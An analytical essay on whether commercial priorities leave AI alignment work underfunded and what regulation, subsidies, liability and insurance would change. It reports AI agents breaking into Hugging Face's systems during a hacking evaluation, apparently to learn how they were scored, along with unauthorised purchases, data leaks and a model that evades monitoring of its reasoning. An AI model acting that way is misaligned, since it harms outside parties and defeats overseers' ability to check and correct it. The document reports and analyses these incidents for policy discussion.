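# Whether AI Alignment Work Needs Regulation When Commercial Priorities Dominate

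## The claim and the terms it depends on

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as their developers, users and the public intend. It includes research, such as finding out why a model misleads its testers, and engineering, such as training a chatbot to follow instructions. Much of this work happens at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies depend on sales and on investors who expect them. Economists, computer scientists, executives and officials disagree about whether the companies would do enough alignment work if the law didn't require it. The answer affects whether governments should write rules, pay for research, or leave more of the problem to customers and the courts.

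*The Dual Imperative* (Carvão, 2024), which first circulated in July of that year, argues that containing catastrophic risks will take technical inventions that go beyond today's most capable models. Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive at the Harvard Kennedy School, contends that companies lack sufficient reason to pursue and adopt those inventions unaided, so "regulation is required to create incentives for this research". His examples include liquid neural networks, which keep adapting after training and whose decisions people can inspect more easily. He also separates paying for such research, which he calls a matter of policy, from getting it into products, which he calls a matter of incentives. The distinction matters because a government grant could produce an excellent safety method that no company then uses.

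Carvão supports the claim with precedents. US law shielded social media platforms from liability for what their users posted, and the harms became clear only after the platforms had grown very large. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, which existed to put the company's mission ahead of profit, dismissed the chief executive and then took him back under pressure from employees and investors with money at stake. Carvão also points to concentration, citing the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023.

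These precedents make the claim plausible but don't prove it. Carvão concedes that people might not have foreseen all the harms of social media, and that similar harms appeared in countries without America's liability shield. The OpenAI episode is good evidence that financial interests can override a company's internal safeguards, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI did less alignment work afterwards. Carvão also doesn't compare how much safety research companies do with and without rules, which is the comparison the claim is about.

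### Who benefits from alignment work

Part of the difficulty is that alignment work helps companies sell products. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh start from this point in *Safeguarding the safeguards* (2023), a paper for governments and foundations that want to support alignment. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer when they compare several. Researchers have used it both to improve models' summaries of text, which customers will pay for, and to make models refuse harmful requests.

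Commercial alignment is alignment work that pays for itself by making a product more useful or saleable, such as work that improves a model's summaries. Public-interest safety work mostly benefits people other than the developer and its customers. For example, in research on "model organisms of misalignment", scientists deliberately give a model a dangerous flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, so they can study it. Customers don't choose a chatbot because its developer has done this work. Guest and colleagues list this research among the efforts that reduce large-scale risk a great deal relative to the usefulness they add, though they note that some of their reviewers disagreed with their examples.

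The two kinds of work can be done separately on a single product. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible, then trained it to be harmless. Guest and colleagues cite a tester who used the model between those two rounds. He posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down and received a suggestion to assassinate leaders of the field, with names and reasons. OpenAI never meant to release that version, and there are plausible commercial reasons for the harmlessness training too, since few businesses would want such a model answering their customers. The same round of training may therefore serve both purposes, and an outsider who sees only the total spent on "safety" cannot tell how much of it the company would have spent anyway for the sake of sales.

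Guest and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how far a system acts as its developer intended. That is narrower than the definition given above, which also includes the public. The difference matters because much of the argument for regulation concerns cases where a developer and the public want different things.

Economists explain such cases with two terms, externality and public good. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction that causes it. When a stranger uses an AI tool to make sexual images of a real person, the victim is harmed without having bought or sold anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes this example in its discussion of market failures. A public good is something that many people can use without using it up and that is hard to charge for. A published safety method fits this description. OpenAI researchers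 published work on summarising with human feedback in 2020, and two years later researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, published their own use of the technique to train a helpful and harmless assistant. A company that funds such a discovery shares the benefit with rivals that paid none of the cost.

A binding rule is a legal duty that a court or regulator can enforce. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, obliges providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attack and report serious incidents, and regulators can fine providers that don't. A voluntary commitment is a safety promise that a company can change or drop without legal penalty. On September 29, 2026, the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, agreeing to internal controls on their advanced models, an internal team to check those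 controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties. It also leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities* (2026) noted.

### Four different claims

People who say that alignment needs regulation may mean that without it companies would do almost no alignment work, too little of it, or the wrong kinds, or that their work would give way under competitive pressure. Speakers easily shift between these claims. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, told the BBC in December 2024 that government regulation was "the only thing that can force those big companies" to do more safety research, according to Common Dreams' *'Godfather of AI' Demands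 Strict Regulations*. Taken literally, his statement is about *more* research and is compatible with companies already doing a fair amount, though it sounds like a claim that they do nothing voluntarily.

The claim that there would be almost no alignment work is the easiest to test. It would gain support if companies had hardly any alignment staff or published results until a law took effect, and then suddenly had both. It loses support whenever a company does substantial work that no law requires, and human feedback training is a clear counterexample. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, also gives a reason to expect such work. It models firms whose AI agents divert computing capacity from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as gaming a test. The owner of a diverted agent loses business income, and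 so has a motive to pay for some control over it. A defender of the claim could answer that human feedback training is commercial alignment and should not count. That may be right, but the claim would then be about the kind of alignment work companies do rather than the amount.

Calling safety investment "too little" requires a standard for how much is enough. The usual economic standard is the level at which another dollar of safety work would prevent just a dollar's worth of harm, counting harm to everyone. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) applies a standard of this sort to a model of an AI provider and the firms that build on its system. In that model, the market supplies some safety investment but less than the social optimum, and a moderate legal minimum improves the outcome, but an overly strict one can drive the provider out of the market.

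Strong real-world evidence for the claim would be developers skipping precautions they know about, and that cost little compared with the harm they would prevent, because other people suffer that harm. Evidence against it would be a developer that greatly increased its safety work and found little left to fix, or failures that harmed almost no one except the developer and its customers. Total spending is weak evidence either way, since a billion dollars could be too much for one risk and far too little for another.

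A shortfall also does not imply that adding money will help. In Pinter's model, firms can pay for verification that makes their AI agents less inclined to divert capacity. If all firms verify more while keeping the same AI capacity, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly restores the agents' incentive to divert. People do not necessarily end up better off. However, a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can raise welfare. The model describes a stylised economy and its result should not carry too much weight, but it suggests that safety spending needs to be judged against spending on capability.

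A company could also spend heavily on alignment but on the wrong problems. Guest and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. Developers quickly learn from users and benchmarks whether a model has become more useful, but a fall in the chance of a rare disaster is hard to observe. Competition rewards whatever improves the product now. Developers may also capture much of the value of their systems while bearing a smaller share of the harm from any catastrophe, although Guest and colleagues say they have not tried to measure this. Testing the claim would require looking at which kinds of alignment work companies fund. The claim would be stronger if companies concentrated on following instructions and avoiding embarrassing answers, while research on deception or power-seeking depended mostly on grants. Years of heavy company spending on dangers that no customer has yet noticed would count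 against it.

Alignment work is hard to sort by purpose. Making a model honest helps customers who want correct answers and testers who need to know whether the model is hiding something. Some projects may mainly improve a company's reputation, a practice Guest and colleagues call "safety-washing", and a simple count of safety papers would include them.

The claim that alignment work gives way under pressure is about what happens over time. A developer with a large safety team and sensible policies might still cut its testing short when a rival is about to release a better model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) of a commercially driven "race to the bottom", and says that Anthropic has tried to start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like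 access, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. Anthropic has an interest in whether governments adopt such rules, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that rules of this kind would favour established firms.

BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024) reports a simpler version of the reasoning, which Hinton gave in June 2024. Asked about companies reserving roughly a third of their computing resources for safety testing, he doubted they would do it voluntarily but thought they might not object if all of them had to, because it would be "equally difficult for all of them". Judging the claim requires evidence from periods of real competitive pressure, since a well-staffed safety team in a quiet year is almost no evidence either way. The claim would be supported if companies weakened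 their promises soon after a competitor's launch. A company holding back a profitable model for safety reasons while competitors went ahead would count against it.

### What "needs regulation" means

Regulation is necessary if adequate alignment work will not happen without it, and sufficient if adequate work will follow once the rules exist. Carvão considers it necessary but not sufficient, since he thinks technical invention is also indispensable. Amodei takes a similar position in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants mandatory third-party testing of the most powerful models and wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases. He also accepts that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that a law written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the most serious risks.

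Another reason more alignment work might not be enough, even if a rule produces it, is what Guest and colleagues call a "dangerous valley", where partial progress on alignment makes a harmful release more likely. A very badly aligned system is too risky for its own developer to release, but a somewhat better one may be safe enough to be profitable for the developer and still too dangerous for everyone else. Among other measures, they suggest licensing, under which a regulator could refuse the release. Licensing regulates deployment, and its value does not depend on whether it leads to more research.

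Regulation is also only one form of public action. If safety research is underfunded because it is a public good, a government can pay for it, as it does for other basic science. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the market probably undersupplies exploratory safety research and that public grants "remain essential", though it suggests that compulsory insurance might also help. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* likewise treats subsidies for safety investment as an alternative to direct rules. If correct, these arguments show that public action is necessary, which is a weaker conclusion than Carvão's. Grants seem well suited to supporting neglected kinds of research, but they may do less about competitive pressure, because a company in a hurry can ignore a publicly funded method.

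Finally, "without regulation" is inaccurate because existing law already covers AI companies. Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, points out that they are subject to product liability, negligence and consumer protection law, and that several judges have let lawsuits proceed. In *Slippery slop*, she nevertheless wants Congress to legislate and suggests mandatory testing. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* sees a reasonable case for relying on existing law and favours self-regulation as the most promising way to add to it. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether to add new binding rules for AI.

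The prospect of new rules can also change companies' behaviour before any legislature acts. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, where experts from each company inspect the others' plants. L.A. Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), an opinion piece by a member of the institute's advisory board, credits the institute with making the industry safer, and says that industries generally regulate themselves because they fear disaster and harsher government intervention. A federal authority also licensed American reactors throughout this period. The nuclear case is therefore good evidence that peer review can work alongside binding rules, but we can infer little from it about what an industry would do if it expected no such rules. The same caution applies to the alignment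 work that AI companies do voluntarily today, since they may do some of it because they expect a law.

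## What customers and business users pay for

A company may do alignment work voluntarily because it expects a law or because customers will pay for the result. A business that buys an AI model to answer enquiries, book travel or edit software wants it to follow instructions, stay within its permissions and report when it has failed. If the model invents a refund policy or emails a confidential file to the wrong person, the business loses money and may change supplier. A seller that wants the next contract therefore has a reason to do alignment work even if it doesn't care about public safety.

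The pressure to make AI reliable grows as customers delegate longer tasks. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent, an AI system that acts on a computer by itself, may send a mistaken payment before anyone notices. Reliability therefore limits how much work customers can delegate, and so how much they buy.

OpenAI uses alignment as a selling point. *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 launch page for the model, calls Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". Alongside prices, customer testimonials and scores for coding and mathematics, the page includes a table headed "Alignment". The table lists failure rates on one test of safe computer use of 2.4% for Astra, 9.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A company has little reason to publish such a comparison unless it thinks buyers care about alignment.

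OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which models were given tasks in realistic workplace software for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks tricky, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but every task had a safe solution. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, 18.8% of the time, compared with 3.4% for Astra. The rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 6.8%, and the rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% to zero.

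Ordinary users gain less than these figures suggest, because OpenAI by default also gives the agent a confirmation policy, instructions on when to stop and ask for approval. With that policy, the older model's rate was already down to 8.0%, compared with 3.0% for Astra.

The improvement fits the idea that customers reward alignment, but it doesn't show why OpenAI did the work. OpenAI designed another of its new tests after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Embarrassment, fear of lawsuits and the engineers' own concern would also have given OpenAI reasons to improve alignment, besides sales. Better evidence for the sales motive would be customers who switched to Astra, or paid more for it, because of its alignment scores.

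Astra also became harder to oversee in one respect. Developers read a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI disclosed this prominently and attributed it to technical causes, including Astra's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. A model can evidently behave better on the tasks customers care about while becoming harder to check, though one release can't establish that companies neglect what customers don't ask for.

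### A market with one seller and competing buyers

Nikita Tsoy, a researcher at the INSAIT institute in Sofia, works out the commercial argument mathematically in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In his setup, one provider sells access to a language model to several firms that compete for the same consumers, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot makes an agency cheaper to run, but if it gives a traveller unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers and the provider bears none of the damage directly.

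The parties move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, for example by collecting training data.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and prices settle at the level where consumers buy all of it.

Tsoy solves the game from the last move backwards because the players anticipate later moves. The fee covers the provider's cost of running the model plus a share of what the firm gains from having it. With a flat subscription, a provider whose bargaining power is one half receives half of that gain. The provider therefore profits from safety even though nobody holds it responsible for accidents, because fewer accidents make the model more valuable to the firm, which raises the fee. If the provider charges by the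 amount of text instead, firms use the model less, and the provider has a weaker incentive to invest.

Each unit that a firm sells costs it

c = a + b/n^β

Here a is the cost per unit with a perfectly trained model, including any accidents that no training could prevent. The second term, b/n^β, is the cost of accidents from imperfect training. In this term, n is the effective amount of safety-training data, b is how expensive a lack of data is, and β is how quickly the cost falls as data accumulates. Tsoy bases the formula on scaling laws, the regular patterns in how AI systems' errors shrink as their training data grows.

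Suppose b is 0.4 and β is 0.5, so that the accident cost per unit is 0.4 divided by the square root of n. This cost is 0.04 with 100 training examples, 0.02 with 400, and 0.01 with 1,600, so each halving takes four times as much data. If these amounts are in dollars and the firm sells a million units, going from 100 to 400 examples saves $20,000, and going from 400 to 1,600 saves another $10,000. At $20 per example, the first increase costs $6,000, well below what it saves, but the second costs $24,000, more than it saves. Counting only these savings, the firm would stop at about 460 examples and accept the remaining accidents, because adding more examples would cost more than it saved.

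The provider's data counts for less than the firm's own data because it is less specific to the firm's work. Tsoy raises the amount of provider data to a power below one before adding it to the amount of the firm's data. If the power is one half, 10,000 examples from the provider count as much as 100 of the firm's own. However, the provider's examples help every customer at once.

### Who invests too much and who too little

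In Tsoy's analysis, competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take business from its competitors, which benefits the firm but not the industry as a whole.

They may also spend more than is best for firms and consumers together, depending on how similar their products are. Tsoy measures similarity from 0, for unrelated products, to 1, for identical ones. With four firms, a β of 0.5 and the provider's investment held fixed, Tsoy's formulas imply that at a similarity of 0.5 the firms aim for about 59% more effective data than would maximise industry profit, but about 8% less than would be best for firms and consumers together. At a similarity of 0.8, they aim for roughly twice the amount that maximises industry profit, and about 7% more than is best for firms and consumers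 together.

Adding competitors doesn't always make products safer. Each new firm reduces the others' sales, and a firm with fewer sales saves less by preventing accidents. When there are few firms, one more can therefore reduce the total amount of safety data. The total rises when there are many firms, because the provider can charge so many customers that its own investment outweighs this effect.

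The provider pays for all of its safety work but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose it gets half of each customer's gain through a subscription, and the power that discounts its data is again one half. As long as customers are still adding data of their own, the provider collects only a quarter as much data as would be best for the whole industry. Customers would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but they don't, because each bargains alone after the provider has already invested. If the provider does so much that customers stop adding their own data, it may invest too much or too little, because competition among customers pushes its investment up while bargaining holds it down.

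Customers might also consider an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In Tsoy's analysis, having this option lowers the fee a provider can charge but doesn't change how much the provider invests in safety. A firm that switches usually ends up with less safety training in total, because it no longer benefits from the provider's work.

### What rules would do in this market

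A minimum standard for the firms' finished products has no effect if it requires only what they already do. A stricter standard raises safety, and the provider never responds by investing less. Tsoy contrasts this result with earlier work by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, in which weak safety rules could backfire, and attributes the difference to the earlier work's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. A very strict standard may still lead firms to stop using the AI model.

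A minimum standard for the provider leads customers to do less themselves. Suppose each customer wants the equivalent of 400 examples and the provider supplies the equivalent of 100, so each customer adds 300. If a rule makes the provider supply 200, each customer adds only 200, and the total stays at 400. Accidents fall only if the rule requires more than 400. A lower requirement can still be worthwhile, because the provider does once what every customer would otherwise do separately, which raises the industry's combined profit.

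Fines for accidents raise b, the cost of having too little data. In the example above, doubling b would raise the amount of data the firm wants from about 460 examples to about 740. Fines also reduce everyone's profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise both safety and profits but cost public money. They should go to customers if customers are still adding safety data, and to the provider if customers have stopped, because this raises the total amount of data. A subsidy to the provider also supplies the payment that customers fail to organise, and the government could recover some of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

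In Tsoy's analysis, moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes nobody's safety investment, because the provider raises its fee to cover the risk. New liability encourages safety by making accidents more expensive, but it also discourages investment by making the whole business less profitable. The first effect is stronger if training can prevent most of the accidents in question.

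These results assume perfect enforcement, firms with similar costs, and an AI model that doesn't let one firm drive the others out of business. They are theoretical, so they show the direction of effects better than their size. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also leaves out direct harm to consumers. Including that harm doesn't necessarily justify more safety spending, because safer products sell more, and the extra sales bring some accidents that training can't prevent.

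Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, which is the most important limit. The cost formula describes frequent, fairly minor errors, such as toxic language and bad advice. These errors decline smoothly with more data, and the firm pays for them. The formula doesn't apply to a rare disaster whose victims are mostly outside the market.

### Whether buyers can tell what they are getting

The firms in Tsoy's analysis know how much safety work the provider has done before they agree on a fee, but real buyers often don't. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, consider which customers are likely to demand safety. Their conclusions are informed expectations based on desk research and dozens of confidential interviews, not measurements of demand.

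They expect businesses to demand more safety than individual consumers do. Established companies are cautious, and their IT and security departments watch how staff use new tools. Industry insiders generally expect businesses to become the largest source of AI revenue, which strengthens the case that the market will reward alignment. But some of this demand for safety comes from laws that already apply to the customers. Companies have to comply with the rules of their own industries, and a power grid operator may face liability if an AI system disrupts the grid.

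Consumers may worry much more about a breach of their own data than about a model that makes cyberattacks easier. Consumer products usually make money by attracting many users and keeping them engaged. Governments are probably the most cautious buyers and the most likely to consider wider dangers, though they may also press developers to remove safeguards for military or police work. A developer that keeps its best model for internal use doesn't have to satisfy outside customers with that model.

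Even careful businesses find it hard to compare products. Developers publish model cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and risks, but these follow no common format and are written mainly for technical readers. CNAS concludes that a business may unknowingly buy a riskier system than it wanted, or buy nothing. Insurers could help by pricing the risk, but some have begun to exclude AI from general liability policies because they cannot estimate that risk.

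OpenAI's system card reports that the failure rate fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for Astra, while its launch page reports a fall from 22.0% to 2.4%. For the launch page, OpenAI used a generic set-up so that it could compare its models fairly with competitors'. Both sets of figures point to a large improvement, but a buyer can't use them to work out how often Astra would leak a file in an ordinary office, because OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke failures.

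A large business can run its own trial, which works well for finding common faults. If a fault occurs in 3% of tasks, a trial of 100 tasks has about a 95% chance of revealing it. If it occurs in one task out of 10,000, the same trial has about a 1% chance. Trials therefore give developers a strong reason to fix common faults and a much weaker reason to fix rare ones, even where a rare fault would be far more damaging.

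### What happened with seat belts

Many car buyers in the 1950s wrongly believed that a passenger thrown clear of a crash was more likely to survive than one strapped inside. Researchers at Cornell University found that ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Despite the misconception, Ford advertised its 1956 models on safety and offered seat belts as an option, which cost $9 according to *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026). The campaign didn't last. According to The Henry Ford museum's catalogue entry, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, it didn't increase car sales, and many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell."

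Ronan disputes that conclusion in *Seat Belts* (1979), a study for the US Department of Transportation. Although the belts were uncomfortable and General Motors was trying to discourage their adoption, one in seven buyers of new Fords ordered them, far more than Ford had expected. Ronan thinks Ford had the resources to correct the public's misconceptions, and that its retreat delayed progress on car safety for almost a decade.

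The disagreement over whether safety sells is partly about what counts as selling. A substantial minority of buyers would pay for seat belts. But *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, an enthusiasts' history from Mac's Motor City Garage, reports that Ford neither gained nor lost ground against Chevrolet, its main competitor. Historians still argue about why Ford gave up the safety campaign. A company that judged it by market share could reasonably have called it a failure, even though it had uncovered demand.

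Volvo made the modern three-point belt standard in its PV544 in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the patent for free, according to Volvo Cars' *Debunking 7 myths around safety belts*. American law didn't require belts in new cars until nine years later. Arbel credits Volvo with seeing that consumers cared about safety, and uses the story to argue for rewarding AI companies that do the same. Volvo did become famous for safety, but one company's success is limited evidence about a whole market, and its belts were only part of its appeal. Its approach was more practical than Ford's because buyers who trusted the brand didn't have to work out whether a belt was worth $9. An AI developer with a reputation for reliability could benefit in the same way.

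People also don't always use the safeguards they are given. The University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022) reports that only about 15% of Americans in the 1980s said they wore seat belts, well after the law required them in new cars. Business users of AI may likewise switch off a confirmation step that keeps interrupting their work.

Seat belts should have been easier to sell than much of alignment work, because buyers could see them and the belts protected buyers and their passengers. Customers usually can't see public-interest safety work, such as stopping an AI model from helping someone attack a hospital's computers, and it usually protects people other than those who pay for it.

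## Harms to outsiders, limited liability and shared research

A developer can satisfy every customer and still do too little alignment work, because it pays the whole cost of a precaution and receives only part of the benefit. Some of the benefit goes to outsiders, some comes from avoiding losses larger than the company could pay, and some goes to rivals who copy its research. These three problems affect different kinds of alignment work.

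### Harm to people outside the transaction

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents ran on versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks, according to a company statement quoted by Cyber Daily. This was sensible because testers can't tell whether a model could have done a task it refused. But OpenAI chose the precautions for the test, and Hugging Face had no say in them and had to clean up afterwards. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials, and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.

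According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI didn't intend to release the models that carried out the break-in, so no customer would have paid more for a better-isolated test. No malicious user directed the agents, either. METR, an independent evaluator, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

OpenAI bore some of the consequences itself. It hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its account of what the models had done (OpenAI, 2026). It also tightened the security of its testing environment, which it says will slow its research. California sued it in November (Los Angeles Times). These consequences give OpenAI a reason to be more careful, but they arose because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and OpenAI traced it to its own models. If nobody had noticed the intrusion, OpenAI might have faced none of them.

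The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), explains that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread across many people, arrive late or are hard to trace. An AI-assisted scam that takes $20 from each of a million people does $20 million of harm, but few victims will find a lawsuit worthwhile. A hospital that suffers a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used.

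Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability law will make developers pay these costs. One company may train a model, another build an application on it and a third deploy it, and then a user may misuse it, so each can blame the others. Outsiders also know little about how developers manage risk. According to Tech Policy Press, most American tort liability depends on negligence, a failure to take reasonable precautions. A victim who can't find out what precautions a developer took will struggle to show that they were unreasonable. As of February 2026, there was also no established way to check a developer's judgment that a risk was acceptable before it released a model.

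This gap mostly affects safeguards against misuse, secure isolation of models during testing, and work to make agents respect the property of people other than their users. It has little effect on commercial alignment work, such as helping models follow instructions.

AI also benefits outsiders. Stout (2026) argues in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* that the capabilities that create risks are also needed to defend against them, and that defensive tools should spread widely. If a software supplier uses AI to fix a flaw in a hospital's systems, patients benefit without paying the AI developer. If developers must pay for every harm but collect only some of the benefits, society could end up with too little useful AI.

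That is a good reason to be cautious about restricting the supply of AI, but a weaker reason to accept careless testing. More secure testing may delay research, but it doesn't stop a hospital from using AI to defend itself. Stout would prefer clear rules against particular kinds of misuse, perhaps with identity checks for customers who want the most sensitive capabilities. Such rules could deter a criminal customer, but the break-in at Hugging Face didn't involve a customer.

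### When the harm is larger than the company

Even if courts could trace every harm and order the responsible company to pay, the company would have too little reason to prevent a very large disaster, because it can't lose more than it has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it might cause.

In 2026, Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, gave the example of a malicious actor using an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, when Anthropic is worth only $800 billion. He concluded that companies have "little incentive" to avoid such catastrophes if doing so is costly today (quoted in Baker, 2026, *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*).

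Suppose a precaution would cut the probability of this attack by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 0.3% to 0.2%. Multiplying the reduction by the loss gives the value of the precaution:

- For society, 0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion.
- For the company, 0.001 × $800 billion = $0.8 billion at most.

If the precaution costs $3 billion, society would gain a net $2 billion, but the company would lose at least $2.2 billion by paying for it. A company that cares only about its finances would not take the precaution.

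The problem arises only when the harm exceeds what the company can lose. If the attack would do $100 billion of damage and the company had to pay for all of it, the precaution would be worth $100 million to both the company and society. Once the damage exceeds $800 billion, the most the company can lose, the precaution's value to the company stops rising, even if the damage would be $50 trillion. Noema makes the same point about harms beyond what a company can pay or insure. Limited liability therefore leaves a company's incentive to fix ordinary faults largely intact but weakens its incentive to work on extreme risks, such as a model that helps terrorists start a pandemic or escapes human control.

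Baker thinks "little incentive" is too imprecise and tries to measure the shortfall. He gives the $5 trillion event a probability of 1 in 10,000 and assumes that claims of $400 billion would bankrupt the company, since much of its market value is goodwill. Under these assumptions, removing the risk is worth $500 million to society but only $40 million, or 8% as much, to the company.

The shortfall in spending is smaller than that, because the first precautions usually achieve the most. Baker's figures imply that each $20 million spent cuts the remaining risk by a factor of ten. On that assumption, the company would spend $13.3 million, more than a third of the $35.2 million that would be best for society. The lower spending would leave about $109 million of expected harm, compared with $8.7 million at the higher level, so a company with a substantial safety budget can still leave far too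 much risk.

These numbers are illustrative, and the $400 billion limit probably understates the company's incentive, because shareholders would still lose the full $800 billion even if victims could recover no more than $400 billion. The incentive also grows with the company's value. Anthropic expects to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion (Khomyn, *Anthropic's record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights the growing risks*). At that valuation, the precaution in the earlier example would be worth up to $2 billion to its owners, compared with at most $5 million for the owners of a developer worth $5 billion. Small developers with dangerous models therefore have the weakest financial reason to prevent a catastrophe.

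A high valuation doesn't guarantee that a company could pay its victims, since much of its value depends on profits it has yet to earn. In June 2026 Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That would just cover the estimated $125 billion of damage from Hurricane Katrina, if no other creditor had a claim. The COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, more than 120 times as much. Lawfare uses both disasters to show how far the damage from AI could exceed what a single developer could pay.

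Insurance currently adds little protection. OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI lawsuits*. Anthropic has told investors that even the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports. Victims or taxpayers would have to bear the remaining losses. A developer that expects the government to rescue it has even less incentive to take care, a problem that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls "charity hazard".

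### Research that rivals can use

A developer that expected to pay for all the harm its own models caused would still have too little reason to fund research that helps everyone. Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI models costs $100 million to develop and would save each of five developers $40 million. The method is worth $200 million in total, but a developer that pays for it alone loses $60 million. If all five shared the cost equally, each would pay $20 million and come out $20 million ahead. But each would do better if the other four paid, so the project may never start.

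The inventor could keep the method secret to gain an advantage over its rivals, but then the other four developers' models would remain less safe. Publishing the method would protect more people but weaken the inventor's reason to pay for the work. Patents can solve this problem for some inventions by letting the inventor charge others for using them. They are less useful for a training method, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a rival is using it.

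The problem most affects basic research that applies to many models, such as explaining how a model reaches its answers, measuring dangerous capabilities and finding ways to supervise systems that outperform their human overseers. Cristian Trout argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that large upfront costs make the problem worse, because a developer must pay for research before anyone knows whether it will succeed. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the remedy he proposes, but his point about upfront costs doesn't depend on that remedy. The problem is much smaller for work specific to one product, such as correcting the permissions of a company's email agent, because rivals gain little from copying it.

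Khomyn describes AI safety as a whole as a public good and predicts that, without mandatory standards, companies will lose money on their investments in it. This is too sweeping, because customers pay for some alignment work. Her explanation is that each developer bears only a fraction of the cost of getting safety wrong, which describes harm to outsiders rather than a public good. The distinction affects what a remedy can achieve. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) presents liability as one of the strongest incentives to prevent harm. Liability gives a developer a reason to use the safety methods it already has, but it doesn't repay the developer for inventing a method that its competitors then use for free.

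The public value of shared research could be very large. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) summarizes an estimate by the Stanford economist Charles Jones that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP each year, about $290 billion, on reducing existential risk from AI. The estimate depends heavily on how likely extinction is and how much the spending would reduce the danger, and nobody knows either with much confidence. It is better evidence that a large public budget could be justified than that $290 billion is the right amount.

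### Reputation, recruitment and fear

Companies nevertheless publish safety research, and they have reasons to protect outsiders even when no court would make them pay. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic has warned investors that failing to manage AI safety risks could damage its brand and financial results. Customers may avoid a developer whose model helped attack a hospital, even if their own experience with it was excellent.

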